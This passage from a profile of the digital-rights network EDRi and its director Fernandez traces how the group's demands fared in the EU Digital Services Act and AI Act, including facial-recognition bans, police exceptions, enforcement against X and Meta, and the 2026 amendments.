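The deadlines did not survive. They had never been Didier's idea alone: in EDRi's *DSA should promote open and fair digital environment* (2021), published that June, EDRi had already attacked a 24-hour limit in the lead committee's draft. The lead rapporteur, the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose, gave up on deadlines in November 2021 because she found no support for them, as Table.Media's *DSA* (2021) reports. Parliament approved the DSA on 5 July 2022 with 539 votes in favour. The result meets some of the demands of Fernandez and EDRi fully and others only in part:

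| Demand | Final law |
|---|---|
| No fixed deadlines for removal | Platforms must decide on reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" |
| No general monitoring | Governments may not oblige platforms to monitor everything that users post |
| Independent impact assessments involving affected groups | Very large platforms assess their own risks every year, and outside auditors check their compliance |
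| Trusted flaggers free of state influence | National regulators appoint them; they must be independent of platforms but may be public bodies |
| Recommender systems without tracking | Very large platforms must offer at least one option without profiling |
| An end to surveillance advertising | No adverts based on profiling minors or on sensitive data such as religion; most other tracking continues |

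"Very large" platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Their risk assessments must cover the spread of illegal content and harm to public debate and elections. The platforms carry out these assessments themselves, whereas Fernandez wanted independent assessment.

Trusted flaggers ended up with less power than EDRi's allies had feared. Breyer had warned that the Legal Affairs Committee would turn them into "trusted censors" whose reports a platform would have to act on without checking. Under the final law, platforms give their reports priority but still decide whether to act on them. Their role remains unsettled. Nearly four years after the law's adoption, *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), from two EDRi members, responded to a Commission consultation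 on guidelines for trusted flaggers.

In *The DSA should pave the way for systemic change* (EUbusiness, 2022), EDRi called the vote "a victorious day for human rights online" but complained that the law "fails to fully dismantle the surveillance-ads business model". The ban on using sensitive data covers only platforms that show adverts to their own users, so advertising networks on ordinary websites can still use such data. Chantal Joris of ARTICLE 19 added that the system for reporting content would probably still lead companies to remove lawful posts to limit their liability.

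A MacArthur Foundation profile from about 2025 reports that Fernandez considers the DSA rights-enhancing because it maintains free speech online and obliges platforms to address the harms they cause. The foundation was paraphrasing her in an article about its own grantee's achievements. This view need not conflict with her 2021 article, since the deadlines she had opposed were gone, but the profile does not mention her main complaint about advertising.

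### A harsher academic judgement

In *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?*, the Viennese political scientist Falkner (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She collected 664 policy demands from specialist press coverage between 2019 and 2022. For the four most disputed questions, which were tracking, illegal content, harmful content and platforms' liability, she ranked the options by how far they would have regulated platforms beyond existing law. Lawmakers chose the second-weakest option on tracking and the weakest on the other three.

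Falkner and EDRi broadly agree on tracking. Falkner is slightly too severe when she treats a non-profiling option for users as a proposal that lawmakers passed over, since the DSA does require very large platforms to offer one for recommended content.

Falkner's scale for illegal and harmful content puts a general duty to monitor users' posts at the end most favourable to citizens, whereas EDRi regards such a duty as mass surveillance. Falkner therefore counts the ban on general monitoring as a defeat for citizens, while EDRi's statement counts it as a victory. She concedes that the outcome looks better to someone who ranks free speech far above other values, but privacy is also a reason to oppose monitoring. *Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union* is closer to EDRi's view, and examines how EU rules, including the DSA, expand platforms' capacity for surveillance in ways that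 also serve governments.

Her research shows that the platforms' own lobby, DOT Europe, like EDRi, insisted on keeping the monitoring ban and limited liability, and it got both. EDRi's success on these points is weak evidence of its influence, since some of the richest companies in the world wanted the same thing. EDRi mostly lost on advertising, where it opposed those companies.

### Enforcement against X and Meta

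EDRi left X in January 2025, during Fernandez's last months as director, because the platform "had become too toxic". It put more effort into its account on Mastodon, a decentralised network with no single corporate owner. The same year, it began using the Digital Services Act against platform companies.

EDRi and its Romanian member ApTI complained about how X treated trusted flaggers. In every language they tested except English, X sent people to a broken reporting form. X then brought the process into line with the law. This was a small, concrete success, though slightly ironic given what Fernandez had written about trusted flaggers in 2021.

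EDRi and its German member GFF brought a complaint against Meta over the profiling behind the company's feeds, a central concern of Fernandez's article. EDRi has not reported a result. Its Dutch member Bits of Freedom went to court, where a judge ruled in October 2025 that Meta had to respect users' choice of feed, so the DSA's modest rule on recommender systems has had some practical effect. In 2025 EDRi also gave eight members a total of more than €100,000 for work on holding platforms to account.

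That December the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for its misleading blue "verified" badges, the poor state of its public advert archive, and obstructing researchers' access to data. EDRi welcomed the fine as proof that EU technology law can protect people from digital harms. The fine did not cover hate speech, and the Commission's investigation into how X handles illegal content, begun two years earlier, was still going on.

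## The civil society coalition on the EU AI Act

In July 2020 the European Commission was drafting an anti-racism plan and preparing the first EU law on artificial intelligence. EDRi connected the two subjects in *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), a paper with recommendations for the plan. It names no individual authors, but it cites research by ENAR, Fernandez's former employer, on data-driven policing. It also cites an article on ENAR's website by Sarah Chander, an EDRi policy adviser with a background in anti-racist organising.

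The paper's main example was predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. EDRi argued that deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't make such software neutral, because a postcode can indicate ethnicity. Chander (2020), in *Technology has codified structural racism*, added that the forecasts lead to more policing of the same areas and people. If two districts each have 100 offences a month but police patrol the first twice as heavily, they might record 20 offences there and 10 in the second. Software trained on those records will rate the first district twice as dangerous, and patrols that follow the rating will reproduce the difference.

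A defender of the software could reply that engineers can test a program for bias, whereas most EU countries keep no record of an officer's ordinary stops. Chander rejected technical fixes for bias altogether. In the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*, she said that a technically perfect system would be a more efficient instrument of discrimination. Her argument is about policing itself, and evidence of biased data doesn't settle it.

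EDRi therefore asked for bans, or "red lines", on predictive policing, indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public, AI at borders, and any use of AI to decide who gets essential public services, even with a human checking the result. It also suggested extending the Racial Equality Directive to policing, which would have closed the gap that had weakened Fernandez's 2016 case against ethnic profiling.

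### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

As an example of harm by AI, Fernandez cited an algorithm that had wrongly classified thousands of people in the Netherlands as childcare allowance fraudsters. "It's hard to get justice when your opponent is an algorithm", she said in *EDRi*, a page by the Adessium Foundation, one of the network's funders.

The Dutch tax authority used a program that scored applications for childcare allowance for the risk of error or fraud, and for a time one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. Many parents then lost the allowance and had to repay all of it, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

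Her summary blames the algorithm for too much. The algorithm helped choose whom to check, but officials also pursued all the customers of suspected childcare agencies without using it, and the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. Rules on AI could have exposed the algorithm's use of nationality, but they wouldn't have stopped the state from demanding repayment.

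### Reclaim Your Face

In late 2020, EDRi and its members launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign against what they call biometric mass surveillance, the untargeted use of facial recognition and similar tools on people in public. Ella Jakubowska, who led EDRi's work on biometrics, said in the 2023 interview that many people had told the campaigners they were asking for the impossible. The campaign's partners included a European trade union federation, a Spanish Roma foundation and Football Supporters Europe.

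The campaign's formal petition gathered only about 80,000 of the million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond. But the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 already contained a partial ban on live facial recognition by police. Two months later, the EU's data protection regulators called for a ban on facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces. Jakubowska, quoted in Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021), told lawmakers they must heed that call. The regulators' support probably mattered more than the petition, since they had no campaign to promote.

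EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) says that facial recognition in London trials was right only about 19% of the time, despite police claims of high success. Both sides can be correct, because they can measure accuracy differently. If 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten are wanted, a system that spots nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will produce about 59 alerts, of which 50 are false. The police can say the system cleared 99.9% of innocent people, while campaigners can say about 85% of its alerts were wrong. The technology has improved a great deal since those trials ended in 2019, which weakens the argument from error but strengthens the campaign's other objection, that people lose their anonymity in the street.

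### From 115 organisations to 150

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses and allowed "high-risk" ones subject to duties such as documentation and testing, while most systems faced no new rules. It placed almost all the duties on providers, the companies that develop AI, rather than on deployers, the companies and authorities that use it.

On 30 November 2021 EDRi and nine other organisations published a joint response, which Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) reproduces. The text gives the number of supporters as 114, while AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115. The supporters included ENAR, drivers' and couriers' unions, disability groups and the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for its work on catastrophic risks from AI.

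The organisations wanted longer lists of bans and high-risk uses, and a way to update both as technology changed. They also wanted deployers to assess the effects on people's rights and register each use in a public database, and they wanted a right for those affected to get an explanation and complain. Other demands concerned accessibility, energy use and technical standards. The coalition's list of bans did not include EDRi's earlier red line against AI in deciding access to public services, so the broader coalition asked for less than EDRi had alone.

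The European Parliament backed several of the bans on 14 June 2023, as EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023) reports. The Council wanted more freedom for police and border authorities. On 12 July, as negotiations began, ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023) announced a second statement. Its full text, in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, is more defensive than the first statement. The coalition asked negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security and to remove a clause letting companies decide that their own systems were not high-risk. It also asked for clear duties on developers of general-purpose AI, so that the burden wouldn't fall on smaller firms using their models.

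Chander led this work for EDRi and coordinated the coalition, while Jakubowska concentrated on facial recognition. Fernandez directed EDRi, which employed them both. She was more visible in public debate about power and lobbying, as on a panel at the European Parliament in October 2023 that Greens/EFA's *Reclaiming our digital future* (2023) advertised.

### Demands and final text

Negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The coalition published its assessment in April 2024 in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The table compares the July 2023 demands with the Act as adopted in 2024, before the later amendments.

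| Subject | Coalition's demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Full ban for everyone | Ban on police use, with three exceptions |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Full ban in public spaces | Allowed as high-risk; police need authorisation |
| Predictive policing | Ban on forecasts about people or places | Ban only on forecasts about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
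| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; police and border use allowed |
| Migration control | Ban on profiling migrants and on forecasts used to stop migration | No specific ban; some uses count as high-risk |
| National security | No blanket exemption | Act does not apply to systems used solely for this purpose |
| Impact assessments | All deployers of high-risk systems, with affected people taking part | Public bodies and some companies; no duty to involve outsiders |
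| Registration of police systems | Public database | Limited information in a non-public section |

Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as trafficking. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* gives the other two exceptions, one for imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks, and one for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The listed crimes include murder, terrorism, drug trafficking and environmental crime.

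### "Partially successful"

In about 2025, Fernandez told the MacArthur Foundation that the coalition had wanted limits on the most harmful uses of AI, with a focus on policing, migration control and the public sector. She said it had been "partially successful", with "a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control".

The table supports the exception, which covers two of the three areas she named, so "partially successful" seems generous. The coalition did better on the third. The Act classifies AI that decides on public benefits as high-risk, so an authority using a system like the Dutch one has to assess its effects on people's rights and register it publicly. The Commission's draft included neither duty.

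The coalition also got part of what it wanted on policing. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, notes that the final Act has more bans than the draft and credits EDRi, Access Now and similar groups, along with official bodies. The added bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as race or religion) partly meet demands from the 2021 statement. Another new ban stops companies from scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, as Clearview AI had done for police customers. In 2024 Fernandez wrote that EDRi's "fingerprints" were in all major EU technology laws, and that advocacy by EDRi and its allies had put the dangers of facial recognition on lawmakers' agenda. Their influence on the agenda is easier to defend than any claim about who won a particular clause.

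Her verdict leaves out a defeat that had little to do with police. Companies kept the right to decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, which the coalition blamed on heavy lobbying by industry. The loophole is smaller than the coalition suggested, because companies must register that decision and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, but nobody routinely checks the companies' judgement.

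In the 2023 interview, Chander attributed to Fernandez the remark that EDRi was "very much the underdog", and lobbying figures give it some support. According to an NGO analysis in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, the digital industry spent €113 million on lobbying in the EU in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. EDRi spent about €2.4 million in total in 2025. The spending gap explains less about the exceptions for police, where the main opponents were governments with votes in the Council.

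### The case for the exceptions

Statewatch's *Cop out* describes German authorities' interest in facial recognition, Czech interest in predicting crime and Swedish tests at the border. When announcing the deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the Council cited the need to preserve police forces' ability to use AI.

The best case for the exceptions begins with child abduction. If cameras at a railway station could find an abducted child within the hour, a total ban would put everyone else's privacy ahead of her safety. Officers already search crowds and recordings by eye, and software does the same thing faster. The Act also requires a national law permitting live facial recognition, limits on time and place, and approval by a court or independent authority. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Publishing details of police systems could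 help criminals avoid them. The EU treaties leave responsibility for national security to each member state.

The coalition replied that the system has to scan every passer-by to find one face. A country that installs the cameras to find missing children can later widen the list of purposes. Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground* gives a possible example from the Czech Republic, where the government adopted a proposal to legalise facial recognition at international airports, and campaigners warned that it could spread to other public spaces. They also feared that the Act would legitimise a practice that no EU country had explicitly authorised. The Act does this, but it also requires a specific law for police who had been experimenting without one, and it leaves governments free to ban the practice completely.

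The coalition accepted that national security could justify exceptions case by case, but said a blanket exemption contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The court has held that governments can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security when they make private companies retain or hand over data. It treats measures the state carries out itself differently, so the objection is stronger for systems run by companies than for those run by an intelligence service.

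The governments' case is convincing when a child has been abducted or an attack is imminent, and the coalition never explained what police should do instead. It is weaker for the long list of suspects, where a conventional search is often enough. It is weakest on secrecy, because a public entry can show that a police force owns a system without revealing where or when officers use it.

### The Brussels effect

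Other countries often copy EU laws, and multinational companies often apply them worldwide because it is simpler than running two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The European AI & Society Fund's *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) lists the United Kingdom, Brazil and California among the places watching the EU's technology rules.

Fernandez worried that an authoritarian government could adopt a European law, exploit its loopholes and claim to be following best practice. She told MacArthur that civil society groups have to be "really careful about the context" in which other countries may reproduce the laws they help to write, and that EDRi consults groups from other regions for this reason. A national security exemption that Belgian judges might limit could cover almost anything in a country without independent courts. Such a government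 can watch its citizens without a European model, but having one makes the surveillance harder for local campaigners and foreign diplomats to criticise.

Jakubowska argued in Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* that the Act should not become the global blueprint. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, regretted in the same article that the Council had watered down the bans, but said that without the Act there would be no instrument to hold the AI industry accountable. Jakubowska also saw a useful precedent, but in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* she located it in the principle that a democracy should ban some kinds of AI. The Act also leaves people abroad less protected, because it doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that they may not sell at home.

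### The 2026 amendments

The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, five months after Fernandez left EDRi, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postpones the duties for AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

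The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The lack of standards is a fair reason not to make companies prove conformity with them, but a poor reason to delay impact assessments, because a police force can consider whom a system might harm without technical standards.

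In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, written before the final negotiations, EDRi, ENAR and about 40 other organisations had asked lawmakers to reject the amendments. They complained that the Commission had published no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately, and that bodies protecting fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents from companies and authorities. The Commission had wanted to drop registration for companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk. The organisations welcomed the fact that Parliament and the Council had both restored it in their negotiating positions, but objected that companies would have to disclose less. After the 2024 elections, a year before the proposal, Fernandez had warned in general terms that trade interests threatened to take priority over protecting citizens.

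The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that 57 MEPs pushed for action after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on X. The ban applies to purpose-built "nudification" apps and to general image generators that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It also prohibits companies, authorities and professionals from deliberately using AI to make such material, but the Act does not cover purely personal use of AI.

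The ban on nudification apps starts applying on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In 2021, the coalition had asked for a quick way to extend the list of banned uses to cover new dangers. The Act doesn't provide one, so even this widely supported ban had to go through the full legislative process.
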